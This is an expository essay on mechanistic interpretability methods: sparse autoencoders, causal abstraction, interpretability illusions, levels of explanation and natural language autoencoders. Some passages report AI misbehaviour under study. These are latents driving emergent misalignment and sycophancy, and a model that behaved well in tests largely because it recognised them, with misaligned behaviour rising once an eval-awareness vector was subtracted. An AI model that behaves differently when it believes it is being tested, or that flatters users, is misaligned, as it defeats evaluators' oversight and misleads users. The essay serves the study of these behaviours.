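In a more direct test, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from features they had chosen, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may have a structure that suits SAEs better, but nobody can check this in the same way because their true features are unknown.

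### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Before they had SAEs for large models, researchers had already found that changing a component can change a behaviour even if that component isn't the mechanism that normally produces it. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to study how GPT models recall facts. They gave the model a prompt about the Space Needle's location and scrambled the representation of the building's name, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring those of certain MLP layers in the middle of the network often brought back the right answer. By editing the weights of an MLP in that region, they could make the model state a different location, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

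*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, found that how strongly tracing pointed to a layer was almost no help in predicting how well an edit there would work. Edits to other layers could work as well or better. A successful edit is therefore poor confirmation of a tracing result. On its own, it doesn't show that the edit's success depends on how strongly tracing picked out that place, that the place is necessary for the change, or that no other place would work better.

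The residual stream makes this less surprising. Suppose layer 6 writes a vector s for Seattle and layer 17 reads it. An editor could change layer 6 so that it writes p, for Paris, instead. But the editor could also leave layer 6 alone and make layer 10 add p − s. If nothing in between uses the vector, layer 17 receives the same sum in both cases:

s + (p − s) = p

The second edit works perfectly, even though layer 10 had nothing to do with the original fact. A steering vector can succeed for the same reason. Later layers respond to whatever is in the residual stream, even if the model would never have put it there.

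### What could cause an answer and what did

Conversely, a unit can be poor for steering the model but probably still be part of the mechanism. Arad and colleagues found a latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 that responds to the word "primary". Turning it up didn't make the model write about anything primary. When it was turned up high, the model wrote "school" again and again, as if the previous word had been "primary". AxBench's method would score this as a failure, but we would expect it if the latent signals to later layers which word came just before. That explanation predicts the output better than reading the label "primary" as a topic.

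Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use a calculation that separates the two roles. For each latent, they estimate how much it contributed to a particular answer as

contribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The vector d is the latent's direction, a is the activation on this prompt and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g is the rate at which the answer becomes less likely as the activation changes. The first factor measures how strongly the latent could promote the answer, and the second measures how far above average its activation was on this prompt.

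Suppose one latent would raise the answer's log-probability by 2 per unit but is at its usual level, while another would raise it by only 0.5 per unit but is 4 units above its usual level. Their estimated contributions are 0 and 2. Changing the first by one unit would have a larger effect, but only the second helped produce this answer. The estimate assumes that the effect stays proportional to the change in the latent over the whole range, so the researchers checked it by steering.

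Researchers compared acceptable and unacceptable answers that a misaligned model gave to the same prompt, and ranked latents by how much their contributions to the two kinds of answer differed. The top 100 latents in this ranking included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 ranked by change in activity. Looking for latents that take part in the mechanism therefore helped to find ones that can steer the model, although a latent can steer the model without taking part in the mechanism.

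The same latent ranked first in two separate investigations, one of emergent misalignment and one of a model that agreed too readily with users' beliefs. Turning it up in models without these problems increased misalignment by 53% and excessive agreement by 40%, more than any other latent tested in either case. It responds to heated political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme writing, so the researchers call it "provocative". It meets both parts of the calculation because it was active in the bad answers and could cause more of them. But a developer who turned it down to stop a model from flattering users would also change how the model argues about politics.

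## What would show that a proposed description is right?

Engineers know exactly how a microprocessor works, so researchers can use one to test methods for explaining complex systems. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. The simulation gives the state of each of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors at every moment. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

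They disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

None of the 186 transistors is specialized for one game, although each appears to be. The chip went on sale in 1975, before any of these games existed. Its transistors form simple parts such as adders, which any program can use, and a game fails if it happens to need the damaged part before its first frame. Testing a different set of games would probably have picked out different transistors. The chip's adders, registers (small stores for numbers) and instruction decoder explain how it works, but each consists of many transistors, and the table doesn't reveal these parts. Researchers could make the same mistake with a neuron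 or latent if removing it spoils only one of the few tasks they tried.

Recording the transistors' activity did not help much either. Some transistors were strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the examples they showed were not directly related to it. A method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into six signals picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real variables, but they explain little about how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from experiments that isolated one operation, or from a better theory. For instance, if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

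### From an effect to a role

Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). In their example from zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupted regions downstream, so the effect overstated the region's own contribution. When other attention heads take over from a disabled one, the effect instead understates the disabled head's contribution.

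To establish a part's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating its operation in advance and predicting what an intervention should change, where, and what should stay the same. Combining interventions can also show how parts depend on one another. Both sides of a mouse's motor cortex show preparatory activity before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the movement was due. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment alone would have shown.

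### Swapping a sum

Causal abstraction gives an exact criterion for a correct description. A high-level algorithm describes a network if setting any of the algorithm's variables to a new value, and making the corresponding change inside the network, always changes both outputs in the same way. Researchers usually make these changes with interchange interventions, taking the value a variable had on one input and inserting it while the network processes another.

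Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute (a + b) + c or a + (b + c). Both give the same answer for every input, so we can't tell from the outputs which one the network uses. We suspect that a certain group of neurons holds the intermediate sum S = a + b, and test this as follows.

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. In the algorithm, S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 7 and 5, and record the activations of the neurons. Here S is 11 and the output is 16.
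3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the activations of those neurons with the recorded ones. If we set S to 11 in the algorithm, the output is 11 + 3 = 14, so the network should also answer 14.

Other hypotheses about the neurons predict other answers.

| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 14 |
| b + c | 13 |
| Only b | 11 |
| Only a | 9 |
| The final total | 16 |
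| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

The prediction of 14 is demanding because 14 is not the right answer to either of the original problems. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the algorithm's answer, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. Like the inhibitor calculation for enzymes, the test checks a specific predicted value, whereas removing the neurons would only show that they affect the answer. The test can still miss a real unit. If the network keeps a second copy of S elsewhere, the answer may stay at 6 even though the neurons hold a + b.

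We can also check a description against the network's mistakes. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner list three conditions that philosophers commonly set for an activation pattern to represent something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only the first condition. We could test the third on our network by looking for problems it gets wrong. If it answers 7 to 1 + 2 + 3 because it got the first step wrong, the neurons should hold 4 instead of 3.

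### When no neuron holds the variable

The intermediate sum S may be spread over several neurons. For example, suppose one neuron holds S + c and another holds S − c, where c is the third input, and the output depends only on the first neuron. On inputs 1, 2 and 3, the neurons hold 6 and 0, and on 4, 7 and 5 they hold 16 and 6. Swapping the first neuron's value gives an output of 16, and swapping the second's gives 6, so neither neuron passes the test.

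But S is half the sum of the two neurons' values, and c is half the difference. If we change S from 3 to 11 and leave c at 3, the neurons have the values 14 and 8, and the output is 14, as predicted. S therefore corresponds to a direction in activation space.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions automatically. The researcher supplies an algorithm and chooses how many dimensions to give each of its variables. DAS rotates the activations from two inputs, swaps the chosen coordinates, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the rotation, to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The researcher then measures how often they match on new pairs of inputs.

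DAS can find a variable that is spread across neurons, and it can represent the variable in a plane or a larger subspace, so it could handle the weekday circle. But it can only test algorithms that somebody has proposed, and there is no systematic way to choose them.

### 45,543 explanations of one small network

A high score would be more convincing if only one explanation could get it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was the case in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

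Starting with circuits, they ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started with algorithms and looked for places in the network where these passed every interchange intervention. They tried only two algorithms on this network, but both fitted perfectly, in a combined 159 ways.

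One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0 when both are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count everything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Both labels are consistent, but they lead to different accounts of how the network computes XOR. The accounts conflict here because we are describing a neuron with three values as a gate with two. "It adds its inputs" covers both labels, so some of the 45,543 explanations may be partial descriptions of the same computation. The 85 circuits may also overlap heavily, since adding a neuron that makes no difference to a working circuit produces another working circuit.

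Even so, Méloux and colleagues found that the problem got worse in larger networks. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These are undercounts because the researchers left out the larger circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

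Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after about four gates. Language models have far more to learn for their size than an XOR network does, so fewer explanations may fit them. Nobody has shown this, and the exhaustive search is impossible for networks of that size.

Méloux and colleagues don't think we can identify the right explanation by choosing the simplest, because several may be about equally simple. They suggest requiring that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states, and that any component it leaves out be shown to have no effect. This would go further than their own circuit test, which deletes everything outside the circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues took a step in this direction when they tested parameter components by having an optimiser partly switch the other components back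 on. Alternatively, we could accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it.

### When the map does the work

DAS looks for variables only along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A network might store a variable in a more tangled form, so it seems reasonable to let the method learn a more flexible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, the test can become meaningless. Any algorithm for a task will fit any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

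1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

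The second and third assumptions are the most important, and Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to satisfying both. If each input produces unique activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and look up the values that any algorithm would give its variables. After a swap, the map can compute the answer the algorithm requires and set the activations to ones that produce it. Even if our adding network computed a + (b + c), such a map would make it pass every test for (a + b) + c, because the map would do the addition itself.

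The proof shows only that such maps exist, so the researchers also tried to train some. They used Pythia language models and sentences like the one about John and Mary. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. The two smallest models, with 31 million and 70 million weights, never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them. With randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing, the alignment reached 100% accuracy. In another experiment, on a small network that compares pairs of vectors, the most complex maps scored over 80% before the network had been trained.

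As the 410-million-weight Pythia model was trained, the accuracy of the linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability, whereas the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout. This suggests that the linear maps were detecting something the model had learned. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task themselves.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, unrestricted maps can find variables it doesn't use, and there is no agreed limit on how complex a map should be. They recommend linear maps when there is good reason to believe the variables are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Those who train probes have faced the same problem for years without settling it.

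Sutter and colleagues' experiments also suggest two checks. One is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network, as Heap and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. The other is to test the map on a different kind of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. A map that had found how the model represents word order should have worked with any names.

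### A direction the network wasn't using

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that just copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h2 + h3

The signal travels through neuron h3. Neuron h1 is disconnected from the output. Neuron h2 is dormant, which means it could affect the output but is always 0.

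Now suppose x is 3, and we want to insert the value from a run where x was 7. Swapping h3 makes the output 7, as it should. Swapping h1 or h2 alone has no effect. But we can also swap the value along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, which depends on their sum. That sum is 3 in one run and 7 in the other, so the swap adds 2 to each neuron. The hidden values become (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

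The swap works perfectly, even though the direction doesn't include h3. It takes information from a neuron that doesn't affect the output and uses it to activate a neuron that is normally inactive. DAS looks for any direction whose swap has the right effect, so it could choose this one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2. On the John and Mary task, certain heads pass the name movers information about which of the two name positions to avoid. Swapping this information between "Mary and John went to the store" and "John and Mary went to the store" should make the model give the wrong name. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction carrying this information, once in the residual stream and once in an MLP layer that, according to the original study of this circuit, contributes very little.

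The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, and how often the model changed its answer. A reduction of 100% would make the two names equally likely.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
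| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The first two rows look suspicious because swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than swapping the entire layer. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect later layers eliminated most of the effect. The same removal only slightly reduced the effect of the residual stream direction. MLP layers are especially prone to this problem. In this model, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output.

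The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer where causal tracing doesn't locate it. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the layer's weights, so such an edit could also work by activating a dormant pathway.

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of their arguments was that an explanation found by DAS is useful whatever the normal pathway is, because it still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model. They also objected that explanations most people would accept can count as illusions under this definition. The copying network shows that whether a direction counts as illusory can depend on the axes we use to describe the hidden layer. We can rotate the axes so that one lies along the supposedly illusory direction, and that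 axis then carries the whole signal while the contributions of the other two cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that in GPT-2 the rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

The reply is convincing if the goal is only to control a model. To show that the direction is one of the model's own working parts, we also need to check whether it still works without its disconnected part and whether swapping the whole component has a similar effect.

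### Practising on known answers

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems whose workings are already known, and interpretability researchers can build such systems. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so users know where each variable is. But compiled weights look quite unlike trained ones. Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore built InterpBench, a collection of transformers trained to match a chosen circuit under interchange interventions, while preventing the parts outside the circuit from affecting the output.

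A method that fails to find a planted circuit is unlikely to do better on a natural one. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work on natural circuits, because planted circuits are small and tidy, and the rest of the network isn't computing anything else.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models. It ranks methods on two tasks, finding a circuit and finding a given variable in the activations. On the first task, the best methods either used gradients to estimate the importance of each connection or learned which parts to switch off. On the second, DAS did best, while SAE latents did no better than the network's own dimensions. Later that year, a competition based on the benchmark brought improvements on both tasks. Combining several methods helped with circuits, and non-linear maps helped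 with variables.

We should interpret these rankings cautiously, because nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary models. The benchmark scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, and Méloux and colleagues showed that very different circuits can do this perfectly. DAS also has an advantage on the second task, because it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark measures. Given Sutter and colleagues' results, we should also check how the non-linear entries score on an untrained model before concluding that they are better at finding variables.

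### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disputes arise because researchers support one kind of claim with evidence for another. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
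| Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Does changing the activations change refusal? | The change works under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the change will work on new attacks |
| On a prompt that got past the safeguards, which change would have caused a refusal? | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

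By this standard, a good score for a latent's label supports only a claim of the first kind. Removing a circuit supports a claim of the second kind, about the prompts the researchers tested.

Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to say which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can't be told apart without swapping an intermediate value. A researcher who finds 85 working circuits could then report what they have in common and which further experiment would distinguish them.

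They consider questions of the third kind largely unverifiable without specially controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for language models in one respect, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with any change to the activations and observe the result. It is harder to determine what the model would have done if it had recognised the request as harmful, because we would have to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm. We can know that only if we have already found the right unit.

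## Must there be one right level of description?

Biologists use atoms, enzymes and organs side by side, without deciding which level is correct. Interpretability researchers often write as if a network had one correct set of parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". If networks do have one correct set of parts, then latents that split, absorb one another or change with the random seed show that the tools aren't good enough yet. If they don't, we should expect some of this behaviour from any tool.

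### The case for natural joints

Chris Olah's research programme is the best-known attempt to find a network's natural divisions. His hope that investigators might check a complete set of features makes sense only if a network has a definite list of them. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended a similarly ambitious goal in 2025, while others were giving it up. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* supplies a philosophical basis by arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. On this view, how well an explanation fits a model is a fact about the model, whatever the researcher wants the explanation for.

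The best evidence that a network has natural divisions is agreement between methods that could have disagreed. Transcoder latents in Claude and neurons in Llama both revealed an intermediate step from Dallas to Texas. Induction heads also form in models of many sizes. But each of these results concerns one small mechanism in a language model, so they don't show that the whole network divides as neatly. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of perfect explanations for a single tiny network.

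### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher giving his own views, questions generalizing from a few cases to the whole network. He thinks there is good evidence for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space. The strong version is that all or nearly all of them are. Researchers often also assume that a person can understand each direction in isolation. If the strong version and this assumption both hold, a long enough list of features completely describes the network.

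Smith's simplest counterexample is a program that repeats a step several times and keeps count. The program needs the counter, but nothing in its input or output corresponds to it. If a network had a latent for such a counter, someone reading the texts that activated it would probably find no pattern, even though its purpose would be obvious to anyone who understood the procedure. Claude's lookup latent for 6 + 9 was a mild example. Researchers misread it until they plotted its activity for every pair of numbers.

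Smith borrows from Wittgenstein to conclude that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. In small Pythia models, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical circuit. But judging by the texts that activated them most strongly, many of these latents seemed to track something narrower.

A longer list can also leave us understanding less. Smith recalls Borges's character Funes, who remembers everything and gives each number its own name, but can't see that this is the opposite of a number system. A large enough dictionary could similarly give every recorded activation its own latent.

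His most far-reaching objection uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess player could look up a stored rule about how knights move, but she would still have to apply it. If applying a rule always required another stored rule, she would never move. At some point, a system must behave correctly without using a representation of what to do. A network might therefore move knights correctly without having a feature for how they move. This could also explain why some London boroughs are missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues took the gaps as a sign that the dictionaries were too small, but the model may name some boroughs without representing them as directions.

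Smith's argument is mostly conceptual, and he doesn't claim to have shown that language models work this way. It is also a stronger objection to features than to joints in general. A tacit rule may not correspond to any direction in the activations, but the weights must still produce the behaviour, so parameter decomposition might isolate the rule there. Someone who believes in joints could therefore accept all of Smith's points and look for joints in the weights. So far, the pieces researchers have found in the weights vary too much between runs to settle whether such joints exist.

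### Several levels, each for its own questions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the search for what they call the One True Decomposition. They note that biological mechanisms are nested. One researcher can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event in a brain circuit, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic, and neither is more real. Which one matters more depends on the researcher's goal. Philosophers call this view explanatory pluralism. Williams and colleagues suggest that feature splitting looks like a problem partly because researchers expect there to be one correct level of detail.

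In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. OpenAI's bracket circuit, which determines how a model closes a list in Python, illustrates all three.

| Marr's level | Description of the circuit | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | End a simple list with "]" and a nested one with "]]" | Knowing the right answer |
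| Algorithmic | Average the open brackets over all tokens so far and compare the result with a threshold | Predicting which lists the model gets wrong |
| Implementational | Two attention heads and their connections | Finding the weights to edit |

Someone with only the computational description would expect the model to close long nested lists correctly, while someone with only the weights could reproduce the model's mistake but might not see why it happens.

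Under pluralism, some descriptions are still better than others, because descriptions at the same level can contradict each other. On one account, the model counts the open brackets; on a rival account, it averages them. In the earlier example of a nested list, both accounts predict "]]" at 10 tokens, but at 20 tokens the averaging account predicts "]" while the counting account still predicts "]]". The real model does fail on long nested lists, so the counting account is false regardless of what a researcher wants to use it for.

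A set of parts can also be useless without contradicting anything. Suppose a biochemist grouped enzymes by the first letter of their names and measured the total amount in each group. If two enzymes in the same pathway share a letter, a total of 10 units could mean five of each, and the pathway runs, or 10 of one and none of the other, and it stops. The total is a real quantity, but it doesn't determine whether the pathway runs. This grouping would fail by the standard of Williams and colleagues, who would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

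They also distinguish what a representation is about (its content) from the internal state that carries it (its vehicle). This removes some apparent disagreements. Researchers can describe the vehicle for the days of the week as a circle or as a set of seven latents and still agree that the model represents the days.

The argument for pluralism rests on philosophy and the history of other sciences, not on measurements of language models. Pluralism could also become an excuse, because a researcher whose units fail one test can always say the units serve another purpose. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook put more weight on combining explanations. They argue that dividing a system into separate problems fails to show how it works as a whole, and they recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover a system's functional organisation.

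### Laws that mention no parts

Some researchers expect the most useful regularities to be statistical, like the laws of gases. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.4 × 10^22 molecules. If N molecules of mass m move in a volume V, their collisions with the walls produce a pressure

p = Nm⟨v²⟩/(3V)

where ⟨v²⟩ is their average squared speed. Temperature T measures their average energy of motion, ½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT, where k is a constant. Combining the two equations gives

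pV = NkT

If we heat a sealed container of gas from 300 to 330 kelvins, the pressure rises by 10%, and we can predict this without knowing what any particular molecule does.

At least one law of this type holds for language models, and it doesn't involve neurons, heads or features. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that prediction loss falls as a power of the number of weights, as long as neither data nor computing power runs short. They estimated that a model with ten times as many weights has a loss about 16% lower.

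Neuroscientists have also found simple regularities by leaving out detail. One group simulated cells in a rat's cortex in detail, each with thousands of inputs, but considered only how the cells respond when something touches a whisker of an anaesthetised rat. A short formula predicted with 97% accuracy whether a cell would fire. It weights each input by its distance from the cell body and how recently it arrived, then subtracts a penalty if the cell has just fired. The same kind of calculation worked for seven simulated cells with very different shapes. But the formula covers only one condition, and the group has not tried the method on language models.

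The gas law works because molecules are interchangeable and so numerous that their random differences cancel out. Swapping the speeds of two molecules wouldn't change the pressure, but if two neurons in a language model swapped output vectors, the model could lose whatever each of them contributed. We therefore can't use a law about average loss to predict whether a model will correctly name the capital of Texas. *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* accepts a similar trade-off, arguing that coarse models have a realistic chance of making predictions that hold in new situations, but only limited ones.

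Statistical laws and parts can also explain each other. During training, a model suddenly gets better at using context, a change that resembles a phase transition in physics, such as freezing. Olsson and colleagues explained this change, at least in small models, by the formation of induction heads.

### What if there is no short explanation?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and attributes this to a flawed assumption at the foundation of the field. Smith also quotes the AI researcher Rich Sutton's remark that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Perhaps a network has no compact explanation.

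The weights of the smallest GPT-2 take up about 250 megabytes at two bytes each. A 10,000-word explanation takes up about 60 kilobytes, roughly 4,000 times less. Unless the weights are extremely repetitive, the explanation must leave out most of what they determine, such as thousands of separate facts about names and places.

The size argument shows that a full account of a language model would be long, but its entries could still be readable. Nobody has a short explanation of a bacterium either. The *E. coli* model with 2,719 reactions is far too long to hold in one's head, and biologists use it by looking up the reactions they need.

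Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a reason to worry about the entries themselves. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as adding numbers one way for calculus and another for physics. "Entangled" means that mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, so that changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind it. They compare such a representation to software full of copied and slightly altered code.

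Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's colour. Because the coordinates are the only input, a researcher can run the network on every possible input and display each neuron's output as an image. One network, which drew a skull, came from a project called Picbreeder. Visitors to the project's website repeatedly chose images they liked, and software bred new networks from the ones that drew those images. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing its computation, then used gradient descent, the standard training method, to teach another network to draw the same skull.

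The two networks drew the same picture of a skull, but the evolved network's neurons built it from orderly parts, while the trained network's neurons were disorganised. Changing individual weights also varied the pictures in more meaningful ways in the evolved networks than in the trained ones.

This shows that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal organisation. It is weaker evidence about what training does in general, because the visitors came across the skull when an evolving network happened to produce it, whereas gradient descent had to copy the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues extend the point to language models only by analogy. A language model learns from trillions of varied predictions, which should favour reusing a mechanism more than copying a single picture does.

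Addition is the example they give of a concept that might be fractured, and other researchers have studied it in language models. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds months, hours and plain numbers with the same neurons, and Claude reuses its lookup latent for 6 + 9 outside explicit sums. But Claude may check a sum by a different method from the one it uses to produce it. For this one skill, the evidence suggests more reuse than the hypothesis would predict, though researchers who look for neat mechanisms are also more likely to publish them.

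### Working without settled units

Without waiting for an answer, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, as it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable test of progress on such a problem, and start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or a linear probe. They develop more complicated methods only if those fail.

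The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector was useful whether or not it was one of the model's natural parts. But steering can also disrupt a model in other ways, so the intervention itself may have caused some of the misaligned behaviour.

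The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The researchers measured progress by how accurately a dictionary of a given sparsity rebuilt the activations, but they couldn't say how small the error had to be for the dictionary to be useful. They learned more from tests such as detecting harmful requests, where SAEs did worse than simple probes.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, is pessimistic about the original goal. He thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The team is more cautious in its post, writing that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, but that more time and investment might change this and others needn't stop trying.

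One commenter objected that researchers can rarely predict the use of a fundamental discovery, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its expected impact within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that methods that examine a model's internals need more resources than those that don't, and that if researchers judge both by the same task score, the work that survives will be what raised the score rather than what produced understanding. Research on enzymes would have done badly under such a rule, because brewers had been making good beer for thousands of years before Buchner pressed the juice from his yeast, and his discovery didn't immediately improve the beer.

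### From an activation to English and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in ordinary English, which avoids having to choose a unit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study.

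1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector, h, in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer under study, reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector, ĥ.
3. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns to predict the vector from the text, and the verbaliser learns to write text that leads to smaller errors.

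This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

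The descriptions have led to discoveries that the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

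They also edited descriptions to change behaviour. When Opus was about to write the second line of the rhyme about a rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and replaced related words too. They reconstructed vectors from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, a prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit did not mention the answer it produced.

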